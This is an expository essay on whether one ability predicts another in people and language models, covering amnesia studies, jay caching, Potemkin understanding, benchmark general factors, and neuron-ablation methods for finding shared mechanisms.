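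In 1981 a motorcycle accident left Kent Cochrane, known to researchers as K.C., with severe brain damage. Afterwards he could not recall any event from his life, although he kept much of his general knowledge, including facts about himself. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. could repeat the question but not answer it. He described his state of mind as "blank", as WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* recounts. Andonovski, Sutton and McCarroll, in *Eliminating Episodic Memory?*, trace the modern idea that memory and imagination share a system to this case.

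K.C. alone is weak evidence for that idea. His accident damaged his hippocampus, a structure deep in each half of the brain that matters for memory and navigation, but it also damaged many other parts of his brain. He may have lost the ability to remember events from his past because of damage to one area, and the ability to imagine his future because of damage to another.

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, therefore tested people whose damage lay mainly in the hippocampus. The study compared five amnesic men with ten healthy controls, according to Scientific American's *Amnesiacs Not Only Forget the Past, They Cannot Imagine the Future*. The researchers gave each person short cues for commonplace scenes, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay, and asked them to describe what they imagined. Four of the patients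 gave descriptions that were less vivid than the controls' and lacked spatial coherence. Some patients could picture only the sky above the beach, according to *From memory to prospection*.

Several simpler explanations don't fit the results. In *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, a review co-written by one of the 2007 researchers, Mullally and Maguire (2014) point out that the patients could vividly imagine single objects, so they had not lost imagination altogether. The patients still could not assemble a scene when the researchers supplied all its parts, so they did not merely lack material. In another group's experiment, amnesic patients told detailed stories about drawings of scenes, so trouble with storytelling, an auxiliary demand of the imagination test, is an unlikely cause. A later study found the same fragmented scenes in seven new patients.

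P01, the fifth patient from 2007, is harder to explain. He was densely amnesic and had lost half the volume of both hippocampi, yet he did well on the imagination tests. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) wondered whether he was an exception, so they looked for a similar patient and found Jon, who had developmental amnesia from hippocampal damage early in life. Jon had lost the same proportion of tissue and could also construct scenes. Brain scans of both men showed activity in what remained of the hippocampus. Perhaps they had enough left to build a scene but not enough to lay down or retrieve a memory.

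The evidence on H.C., another patient with developmental amnesia, conflicts. *From memory to prospection* cites work in which she could not generate past or future events, whereas another study is titled *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*. Mullally and Maguire suggest that people with early damage build scenes laboriously from general knowledge, without really seeing them in the mind's eye. That would preserve the link between memory and imagination, but it would also mean that a person can use general knowledge to get a normal score on an imagination test, so even in humans the score isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

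### What memory and imagination might share

Brain scans of healthy people also suggest a link. Mullally and Maguire describe a core network of regions that includes the hippocampus and parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. In one study, this network was active when people recalled real events, recalled scenes they had imagined earlier, and imagined new ones. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* takes the scans and the amnesia studies together as a sign that remembering and imagining may share functions.

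Overlap on a brain scan is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same region can take part in many activities. Andonovski and colleagues report the philosopher Felipe De Brigard's objection that much the same network is active when people sense the state of their own bodies or process the meanings of words. Neither activity requires picturing an event.

The best-known explanation of the link is that people imagine the future by recombining stored details of the past. To imagine a friend's wedding in a town you once visited, you might take the friend's face from one memory and the town square from another. Schacter and Addis proposed this in 2007 and called it constructive episodic simulation. On this account, imagination depends on memory for its materials, and the two also share a mechanism for combining them.

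Hassabis and Maguire put more weight on space. They think the hippocampus builds the coherent scenes needed for remembering, imagining and navigating. This explains why patients with hippocampal damage get lost. Mullally and Maguire say the recombination account does not explain this, though Maguire is not a neutral judge of her own theory. The scene account also fits the patients who could not assemble a scene even with all its parts in front of them, but damage to a mechanism for recombining details would have much the same effect.

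A different experiment suggests that the damage spares some kinds of recombination. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) gave amnesic patients two tasks that involved working out what might have happened instead. The patients performed about as well as healthy people, apart from a subtle difference. They could take a situation apart, add elements, recombine them and change the order of events.

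Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, cite a study in which people with episodic amnesia weighed smaller, sooner rewards against larger, later ones much as healthy people do, even though they could not simulate future events. The philosopher Carl Craver has argued that such people are not "stuck in time". Planning a six-month project involves some picturing of the future, but much of it is putting tasks in order and working out what happens if a supplier is late. The amnesia studies link episodic memory to imagining scenes, but even in people they give much less support for a link to planning in general.

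### What memory keeps for itself

Some researchers go beyond claiming that remembering and imagining share a mechanism, and treat them as a single process that produces both memories and imagined events. If that were right, nothing in the brain would be specialised for remembering one's own past, and evidence for one capacity would be very strong evidence for the other.

Andonovski and colleagues question how closely remembering the past and imagining the future are linked. Some people with hippocampal damage can generate spatially coherent scenes but still do badly on tests of episodic memory. In a study of adolescents and young adults by Østby and colleagues, the strength of connections within the default-mode network was closely related to how vivid and personal people's memories felt, but only marginally to how they imagined the future. The two capacities also seem to develop at different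 times in childhood.

Other evidence concerns how memories are stored. Hanert and colleagues found that sleep stabilises people's ability to tell similar memories apart, and Schapiro and colleagues found that people retained details of individual items while their grasp of the categories improved. Memories of particular events apparently don't just turn into general knowledge. Researchers can also identify groups of brain cells that carry a memory and show that its later retrieval depends on them. But most of those experiments involve rodents that have learned simple associations, so their relevance to a person's memory of a holiday is uncertain.

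Andonovski and colleagues tentatively propose that some processes are dedicated to preserving records of particular events. Imagination often draws on these records but, unlike memory, does not have to preserve a connection with any one of them. If they are right, damage to the records could ruin a person's memory while leaving much of their imagination intact, as seems to have happened to P01 and Jon. These two cases supply only half of a double dissociation. Memory and imagination would then only partly overlap in people, and how far one could infer imagination from memory would depend on which processes were working.

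### Jays that seem to plan

Other species are a useful test of the fourth premise, that the human link holds in the system at hand, because they are much closer to us than a transformer is. Scrub jays hide food and come back for it. In 1998 Clayton and Dickinson showed that the jays prefer wax worms to peanuts if they buried the worms recently, but choose peanuts if the worms have had time to rot. The birds evidently keep track of what they hid, where and how long ago. Many researchers call this "episodic-like" memory because nobody knows whether a jay relives the event.

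Scrub jays also behave as if they plan. Raby and colleagues (2007) found that jays that were not hungry stored food in places where they could expect to be hungry later. Correia and colleagues fed jays one food until they tired of it, then let them hide two kinds. The birds hid more of the food they would want when they came back for it, even when they were tired of that food while hiding it.

Scrub jays, then, have something like episodic memory and planning. But similar studies of Canada jays and Eurasian jays, which Boyle and Brown also describe, did not find the pattern that Raby and colleagues reported. Those studies differed in method as well as species, so they don't overturn the scrub-jay findings, but they make it risky to assume that findings about one jay species apply to its relatives.

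A simpler mechanism may explain the scrub jays' behaviour. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Episodic Memory in Animals*, describe computer models by Brea and colleagues that reproduce how jays hide and recover food. One model combines associative learning with a record of each memory's age, and strengthens the bird's preference for any hiding place where it later finds its food. A bird that worked this way could appear to plan ahead without representing the future. Even if jays do imagine the future, they might use general knowledge rather than memories of particular events, and researchers have no agreed behavioural test for distinguishing the two.

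Sceptics sometimes argue that most animals lack episodic memory because it exists to support planning, and most animals cannot plan. Boyle and Brown reply that this argument depends on its claim about what memory is for. Memory might instead support learning or help animals recover hidden food, and its purpose might differ between species. It could also have evolved for some other reason long before our ancestors began using it to imagine the future, in which case an animal could easily have episodic memory without being able to imagine the future. Cuttlefish show signs of remembering what happened, where and when, but they have no hippocampus, the structure that seems to connect memory and imagination in humans.

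### Why an exam can be short

Everyday judgements about people rely on a more general link between how someone answers a few questions and how they would answer many others. We accept a driving theory test that covers a small fraction of the situations a driver will meet because people's mistakes follow patterns. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the haiku, a poem whose three lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a single request for a definition will reveal the error.

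They make the idea precise as follows. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant string of text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set S of test items such that

if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who misunderstands a concept will get at least one item in the keystone set S wrong. A language model's interpretation might fall outside H, the set of human interpretations, and match the correct interpretation f* on every item in S but not on all other items. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly deceived a Russian empress.

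Their formal result is that keystones are valid tests for models if models can misread concepts only in the ways people can. This condition is stricter than necessary. Keystones would still be valid if models misread concepts in ways people cannot, provided that no model with such a misreading passed. The rest of the study investigates whether models with such misreadings do pass.

### Defining a concept and applying it

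Mancoridis and colleagues chose definitions as their keystone because they assumed that a person who can clearly define a concept can use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could recognise examples, produce one under given constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. Economics PhD students wrote game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

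The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they did, they failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got about 28% of the recognition questions wrong, compared with 50% for guessing, which the study reports as a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

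Nearly every model defined the concepts correctly, just as nearly every model passed the plain needle test, so a correct definition was almost no help in predicting which models could apply a concept. It could raise the probability of successful application only slightly, for example from 60% to 64% at most.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models' ideas were mistaken but consistent, or inconsistent. They had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which of the two it had written. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Inconsistency may explain some of GPT-4o's failures, but it can hardly explain those of DeepSeek-R1, which failed 52% of the editing tasks.

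Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an automated test using questions from a standard exam benchmark. Whenever a model got one right, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. The rate of disagreement between answer and grade, again scaled so that guessing gives 1, was 0.62. The researchers regard this as a lower bound on Potemkin understanding because it misses cases where a model makes a mistake and then marks it correct. But a model can also misgrade an answer because of an arithmetic slip, or fail to follow the instruction to write a slightly wrong answer, without misunderstanding the concept.

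The weakest part of the study is its comparison with people. No human volunteers did the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept would not make, and some are persuasive. But teachers know pupils who can recite a definition and then get stuck on the first exercise. The researchers themselves acknowledge that a student who states the quadratic formula may have to apply it a few times before we trust her. The second premise of the argument in this case is that defining and applying a concept go together in people, and the researchers assume how closely they do so without measuring it.

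A stricter keystone, which also required correct answers to several recognition questions, helped only modestly. But the standard for success was high, because a model then had to answer all ten further questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would do that only 35% of the time.

Some of the literary tasks also depend on rhyme and syllables, which are hard to recover from tokens, but that cannot explain the failures in game theory. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are no guide to current systems. The logical point holds up better than the rates, since a system can pass a test designed around human mistakes and still make mistakes that people don't make.

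### The order in which children learn

Children learn that a hidden toy still exists well before they can explain how a machine works, which suggests that the later ability depends on the earlier one. If it does, a model that reasons well about machines should also reason correctly about hidden objects.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested this on 230 models that accept images as well as text. They wrote 1,503 questions on 12 abilities and arranged the abilities by the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of cognitive development. In one kind of question, a ball goes under one of several cups, the cups change places, and the model has to say where the ball is. The last stage covers mechanical reasoning, tool use and understanding what others want.

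The models often did better on the advanced abilities than on the basic ones. GPT-4o scored 97% on tool use, against 92% for people, and 85% on understanding intentions, against 82%. But it scored only 53% on understanding that hidden objects still exist, against 88% for people, and 43% on seeing a scene from someone else's position, against 92%. It did slightly outdo people at one basic ability, finding the boundaries between objects. Larger models were better mainly at the advanced abilities, and they were worse at seeing a scene from someone else's position.

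Li and colleagues found that, across models, scores on three of the earliest abilities, including object permanence, correlated only weakly with scores on most later ones. They conclude that models lack the scaffolding on which children build. Yet they also report that most of the basic abilities predicted performance on 26 public benchmarks and on a separate set of higher-level abilities. These results are hard to reconcile. Weak correlations may partly reflect noise, and strong ones may reflect a common cause, so neither kind shows whether one ability depends on another.

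Results for individual models are more informative. GPT-4o did much better at judging what people want than at judging what they see. InternVL3-78B, an open model, showed the reverse, scoring 34% on intentions and 71% on perspective. If both sets of scores are sound, neither ability requires the other in these systems. But of the thirty models with detailed results, seven share InternVL3's pattern and the rest share GPT-4o's. That split is almost too neat, so explanations such as a difference in how the researchers ran or scored the tests are worth ruling out before anyone relies on the contrast.

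A correct answer on these tests does not always show understanding either. Li and colleagues made altered versions of 45 of their questions, changing the picture so that the opposite answer was correct. For example, a bridge that only looks narrower in the distance might become one that really narrows. Some models, including GPT-4o, tended to give the familiar answer to both versions, which suggests that they had learned the usual answer and not the principle. However, a short explanation of the relevant concept in the prompt raised average accuracy by more than 6%, so the models may know somewhat more about the physical world than their ordinary scores indicate.

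Developmental order would be poor evidence of dependence even if models followed it. Children walk before they read, but a child who cannot walk can still learn to read. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) sort the capabilities of language models into 14 domains on three layers, with memory, attention and perception at the bottom and planning at the top. They base this placement on functional support as well as developmental order. Researchers can measure memory in infants, whereas people continue to improve at difficult planning problems into early adulthood. Functional support means that performing one capability typically draws on representations or operations associated with another.

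Fang and colleagues give more weight to functional support where the two criteria disagree. They also note that children's abilities develop in overlapping and uneven ways, and that they have not independently validated the dependencies in their scheme. This seems the right way to use developmental order. It gives researchers a reason to check whether planning in a model draws on memory, but reading the three layers as a finding about models would assume the result of that check.

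### What the manager can take from people

The manager's second premise is strongest for episodic memory and the imagining of scenes. The two usually fail together after hippocampal damage, and the controls make a testing artifact unlikely. The third premise is also reasonably well supported there, although researchers still disagree about whether the two capacities share a store of details, a way of building scenes or some mixture, and memory probably has processes of its own. Both premises are weaker for planning in the broader sense, since people with amnesia can rearrange events in thought and weigh future rewards.

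She can't learn much about the fourth premise from any of this. Testing a thousand more volunteers could make her as certain as she likes of the link in people, but they would all have human brains and childhoods, and studies of scrub jays show how hard it is to establish the same link even in another animal with a hippocampus. She can still use the human research to decide what to look for, such as whether a model uses the same components to retrieve details and to assemble a plan from them.

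Her needle score is also evidence of in-context recall, not episodic memory. The closest K.C. came to that task was repeating the question Tulving had just asked him, which he could do even though he had no idea what he would do the next day.

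## What correlated test scores show

Earlier language models are a better reference group for the manager than people are, and thousands of them have public scores on many tests. Models that do well on one test nearly always do well on another. This supports her second premise but does not explain why the scores are correlated. How far she can trust the pattern depends on the reason.

### The general factor

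In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on quite different mental tests were positively correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, tends to be better than average at puzzles about shapes. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman thought a single quantity, general intelligence or g, caused it. The general factor is the statistical version of that idea, the one dimension that explains most of the shared variation in a battery of tests.

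A common way to measure the strength of the pattern is to compute the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between test-takers. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, its share of the total variation is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

With five tests, the first principal component explains 20% of the variance in standardized scores if the tests are unrelated and 60% if every pair correlates at 0.5. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as typical for people. Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the variation peculiar to each test, so its percentages are not directly comparable with these.

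In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 language models on twelve tests and found a positive manifold, meaning that scores on the tests were positively correlated. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the average correlation between the tests was 0.73 and that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had tried to group the tests into separate abilities from theories of human intelligence, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that structure did not fit the scores. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call the general factor "achievement" rather than intelligence because it looked more like acquired knowledge than skill at new problems.

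A factor can summarise scores without causing them. A cost-of-living index rises when most prices rise, but the index doesn't make bread more expensive. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that mental tests could correlate without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes, and each test draws equally on 50 of them chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25 processes and correlate at about 0.5. The first component of five such tests would account for about 60% of the variation, even though nothing in this mind is general. Each pair of tests shares a different set of processes, and the component doesn't show which ones. Others have suggested that scores may correlate because abilities help each other grow, as reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier.

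Language models also differ greatly in size and in the amount of text they were trained on, which gives their scores an obvious common cause outside the abilities themselves.

### Removing model size

Kearns measured how much of the pattern depends on model size, the number of weights in a model. He used results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that both involve looking up details in a list correlated at 0.93, while judging statements about sport and working out who is lying correlated at 0.11.

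Kearns then fitted a curve that predicted each score from model size, and correlated the amounts by which models scored above or below the prediction. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

A partial correlation does the same job when the relationships are straight lines. If A and B are two test scores and C is a suspected common cause, the correlation between A and B with C removed is

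r(AB without C) = (r(AB) − r(AC) × r(BC)) / √((1 − r(AC)²) × (1 − r(BC)²)).

Suppose scores on tests A and B correlate at 0.82 and have a common cause, C. If C correlates at 0.8 with both, the partial correlation between A and B, controlling for C, is (0.82 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.50. If C correlates at 0.9 with both, it is (0.82 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.05. A fairly small increase in C's correlation with the scores therefore reduces the remaining link between them from substantial to almost none.

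By this formula, the correlation should fall from 0.64 to roughly 0.48 if size accounts for 31% of the variation in each task. In Kearns's data, size accounted for between 12% and 52%. It would have to account for 64% to remove the correlation altogether.

Kearns also makes a stronger claim, that the general factor in such data is a proxy for size. An ordinary factor analysis gave him one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the common variance and correlated moderately with size. His preferred model, which includes size, instead produced two main factors, with 41% and 36%, and a smaller third one. But this model also transforms the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship with ability. When he applied the transformation and left size out, the result was almost the same, 41% and 37%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split because of the transformation, not size. The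 fall to 0.48 is better evidence, and it suggests that size matters but leaves a good deal unexplained.

A correlation that remains after removing the effect of size may not come from a shared mechanism. The number of weights is only a rough guide to how well a developer trained a model, since the amount and quality of the data matter too. Suppose that overall training quality correlates at 0.9 with both scores, and that removing its effect would leave a correlation of only 0.05 between them. If researchers can measure only a proxy that correlates at 0.9 with training quality, the proxy will correlate at about 0.81 with each score. Removing the proxy's effect will then leave a correlation of 0.48 between the scores, even though the two abilities are almost unrelated apart from their shared dependence on training quality.

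Controlling for model size can also hide a real link. Larger models may do better at both A and B because they have a better version of one mechanism that serves both. Controlling for size then removes some of the correlation that this mechanism produces. So even a perfect calculation can't show whether two abilities use the same mechanism.

### Release date and the arrival of reasoning models

Developers of the best-known models rarely publish their size, so researchers often use release date instead. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though many scores were missing. All 28 correlations among the eight benchmarks with enough data were positive, and they averaged 0.82. For the 19 models with complete scores on five central benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Some of that reflects release date, because later models generally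 scored higher on all the benchmarks. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark's scores, the first component's share fell to 77%.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found something similar in a July 2026 leaderboard covering 421 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. The main analyses used only the 96 configurations with all twelve scores. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but with only 96 configurations, the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

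Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened, based on scores from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, and coding. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. The last period began with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension was emerging, separating depth of search from breadth of recall.

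If so, recall would have become a poorer guide to a model's ability to work through a long problem, which would matter a great deal to the manager. But four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. With four models, the first component explains at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the benchmarks are unrelated.

The earlier decline has slightly better support. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to developers specialising. Another possible reason is that models were approaching the maximum on some tests. When most models get over 90% of the questions right, small differences between them are partly luck, which doesn't carry over from one test to another.

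Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He takes the negative ones as evidence that progress in one skill comes at the expense of another, but most of the effect results from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so subtracting it is close to comparing each model's scores with that model's own average. A model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, whatever the models can do.

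Some abilities seem to be more closely related than the general factor alone would suggest. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with coding at 0.53. These results also come from only 19 models.

### Predicting one score from the others

A correlation can be useful for prediction even when nobody knows its cause. Zhu tested this with four benchmarks that imitate paid or multi-step work, hiding each in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. One of the four, GDPval, rates models by comparing their output on professional tasks.

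Release date and scale accounted for 46% of the variation in the hidden scores, the plain average of the other benchmarks for 77%, and a set of three factors for 81%. Using several factors reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), where total variance is 1. This gain was small but probably not due to chance. It appeared only with linear methods, which fitted the data best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. For models like these, a simple average of other scores predicts performance on work-like tests nearly as well as more elaborate methods do.

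The manager has a needle score rather than an average of eleven benchmarks. The closest match in Zhu's battery is a test of reasoning over long documents. In a three-factor exploratory analysis that removed the effect of release date, this test was most closely tied to a factor that also included science questions and instruction-following. GDPval and a test of work at a computer terminal were tied mainly to a different factor. This is only weak evidence that success with long documents may not be the best single guide to project work, because the factors were strongly correlated and the rule Zhu had set in advance supported only one factor.

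How well one score predicts another also depends on the models being compared. Suppose scores on tests A and B correlate at 0.82 across all models. For a model one standard deviation above average on A, the best guess is that it is 0.82 standard deviations above average on B, and the remaining uncertainty is √(1 − 0.82²), or 57% of the original spread. But a manager choosing a model is probably comparing ones of similar size and age. Size and age affect both scores but differ little between these models, so the relevant correlation is closer to the partial correlation, which controls for them. If that is 0.50, her uncertainty about B is still 87% of what it was before she looked at A.

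### Testing more basic abilities

Most benchmarks make many demands at once, so a correlation between two of them can come from almost anything they have in common. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tried to isolate more basic abilities by adapting three tests that psychologists use with people:

- In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which piece is missing from a grid of patterns.
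- In a test of spatial working memory, they open boxes to find hidden tokens and try not to reopen boxes that can't contain one.
- In the Wisconsin card sorting test, they discover a sorting rule from feedback and have to notice when it changes.

Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. In a separate analysis of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. On this evidence, the basic abilities follow the same broad pattern as the abilities measured by standard benchmarks.

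The individual tests fit the pattern less well. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. The second figure comes from six models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. Haznitrama and colleagues also paired the other two tests with outside benchmarks meant to require similar abilities. The box test correlated at 0.43 with answering questions about long passages, and card sorting correlated at 0.24 with switching between tasks. With ten models, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

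Tests of supposedly similar abilities were less closely related than two averages of very different tests. This can happen because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each test and leaves whatever the tests share, including the effects of model size and training. A correlation of 0.86 between two averages is therefore weak evidence of how closely any particular pair of abilities, such as recall and planning, is related.

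The box test is also an example of having information without being able to use it. People who had to remember their own moves scored 0.878 out of 1 on the hard picture version, and people with a written record of their moves scored 0.981 across all versions. The models always had the full record in their input, but several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering the information, while models have trouble using it.

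Difficulty reading the images probably lowered the models' scores. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text to the images, although the text contained no new information. Seeing where the boxes are is an auxiliary demand in a test of working memory. But the stronger models more often lost track of the search, for example by reopening an empty box, than misread the display.

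### Why models are not like a sample of people

A leaderboard of 4,000 models provides far fewer independent cases than a psychologist usually gets by testing 4,000 people. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are copies of a few original models that someone has trained a little further, merged with another model or compressed. If 4,000 entries descended from 20 originals, treating them as independent would be a bit like testing 20 people 200 times each, and the correlations between test scores would look far more precise than they were.

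Kearns's 4,395 models come from the same leaderboard, so this caution applies to his figures too. Zhu checked for the problem in the 2026 data by keeping only one configuration of each model, which left 89. The gain from using several factors hardly changed. This check removes duplicate configurations, but not the similarity between successive models from one developer.

Even unrelated models learn from much the same text, because most developers train on large, overlapping collections from the internet. A developer who adds more textbooks will probably improve a model's scores in both history and chemistry. The two scores would then rise together even if the model used entirely separate components for each subject.

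Developers also know which tests matter and can design each new model to do better on them, whereas people can only practise for an exam. Krakauer describes a feedback loop in which companies optimise for known benchmarks and researchers design new benchmarks with existing models in mind. A company that has the resources to prepare for one famous benchmark can usually prepare for several, which makes the scores rise together.

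Bias can also weaken the correlations. Kearns notes that companies may release only models that did well in internal tests. If a company releases only models with a high enough total score, a released model that is weak on one test has to be strong on another, which makes the tests look less closely related than they are. Adding more entries from the same leaderboard would not fix either kind of bias.

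The things that are difficult for models are also usually different from those that are difficult for people. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which conditions were harder and easier for ten models and for people. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people about as closely as people resembled each other. For the other eight models, the resemblance was close to zero or negative. A general factor may therefore explain most of the variance in both models and people without being the same factor in each.

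### Similar models and new kinds of model

A correlation between A and B in earlier models supports a prediction about a new model if the new model resembles them in the ways that produced the correlation.

Zhu's predictions worked under favourable conditions. Each test set was a random fifth of the configurations, so the models used to fit the prediction included contemporaries of the test models, and sometimes the same model at another setting. Kearns ran a harder test on each of his 19 tasks, fitting the relationship to the lowest 80% of scores and then predicting the top 20%. Predictions based on the other tasks had an average error of 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions based on size alone.

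The errors behind these averages varied widely between tasks. On 13 of the 19 tasks, Kearns's preferred model had smaller errors for the top scorers than for the rest. On the task of working out who is lying, its error was ten times as large for the top scorers as for the rest, even though its fit among the weaker models was better than average for that task.

Predicting one capacity from another is most likely to fail when a developer improves the first in a new way that does not improve the other. In the past, needle-in-a-haystack recall scores rose with larger models, more data and better training, all of which probably helped with planning too. A developer could instead raise the recall score by training specifically on long documents or by changing how the model stores its input. The new model would then have the recall of a much better model without its other improvements. Extra reasoning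 steps could likewise improve a model's planning without improving its recall.

Suppose the manager is considering the next version of a familiar model, built and trained much like the last one. She can reasonably use earlier models' scores to forecast its performance on work-like tests, even though nobody has shown that recall and planning share a mechanism. If the developer has given the new version a different kind of memory, the old correlation is a poor guide, and she would do better to test the model on a small project.

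## How to test for a shared mechanism

The manager's fourth premise is that the link she has in mind holds inside her model. Correlated test scores can't establish this, but someone with access to a model's activations can look for a shared mechanism directly by finding the components that matter for each ability and checking whether they are the same. The studies described here mostly compare grammar with various kinds of reasoning, not recall with planning, but the same method would work for any pair of abilities.

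### From matched prompts to ablation

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of prompts that are nearly identical but have different correct answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Both prompts must contain the same number of tokens, so that the experimenter can compare activations position by position. A model that can't do a task may have no mechanism for it, so Han and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly, and dropped a task for any model that failed more than 40% of the task's pairs.

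The next step is to score every neuron by how much it contributes to the right answer. One could patch each neuron separately and see what happens to the answer, but the models in this study have between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons each. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, from one run on each prompt and one calculation backwards through the network. The score of neuron i is

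score(i) = (z(i, original) − z(i, alternative)) × ∂L/∂z(i).

Here z is the neuron's activation on each prompt, and L measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative. The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which L changes as the neuron's activation changes.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and the gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. If the gradient were zero, the score would be zero, because the neuron would respond to the plural without affecting the verb. The score would also be zero if the neuron affected the verb but had the same activation on both prompts. The experimenter adds up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in the task.

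These scores are approximate because the gradient describes only small changes. If a neuron affects the answer only when its activation falls below 2, the gradient at 3 is zero, but replacing 3 with 1 would still change the answer.

The experimenter then selects the highest-scoring neurons for each task and measures how much the two sets overlap. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% and used the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose each set contains 1,000 neurons out of a million. Two sets drawn at random would share about one neuron, since each member of one set has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the other. If they share 229, there are 1,771 different neurons in all, and the Jaccard index is 229 / 1,771 = 12.9%. The index is lower than the shared fraction of each set, which is almost 23%.

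Finally, the experimenter ablates the neurons selected for one task and tests the model on another. For example, she runs the model on "86 + 15 =" but gives the neurons selected for subject–verb agreement the activations they would have on "86 + 16 =". If the model now gets the sum wrong, addition depends on at least some of those neurons too.

### Why activity is not enough

A simpler method is to look for the neurons that are most active during a task. Neuroscientists find the brain's language network in a similar way, by scanning people as they read sentences and lists of made-up words and looking for regions that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same contrast to language models and found that setting the selected neurons to zero impaired performance on language tasks. Their attempt to extend the method to reasoning gave mixed results, according to Han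 and colleagues. A later study by AlKhamissi's group found neurons that responded to different forms of reasoning, but did not test whether these sets overlapped or whether the model depended on them.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) raises a more basic objection to the language result. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a method that looks for large differences in activity will tend to pick them out. Even rounding these neurons' values can ruin a model's performance. Setting them to zero could therefore impair language by breaking the whole model.

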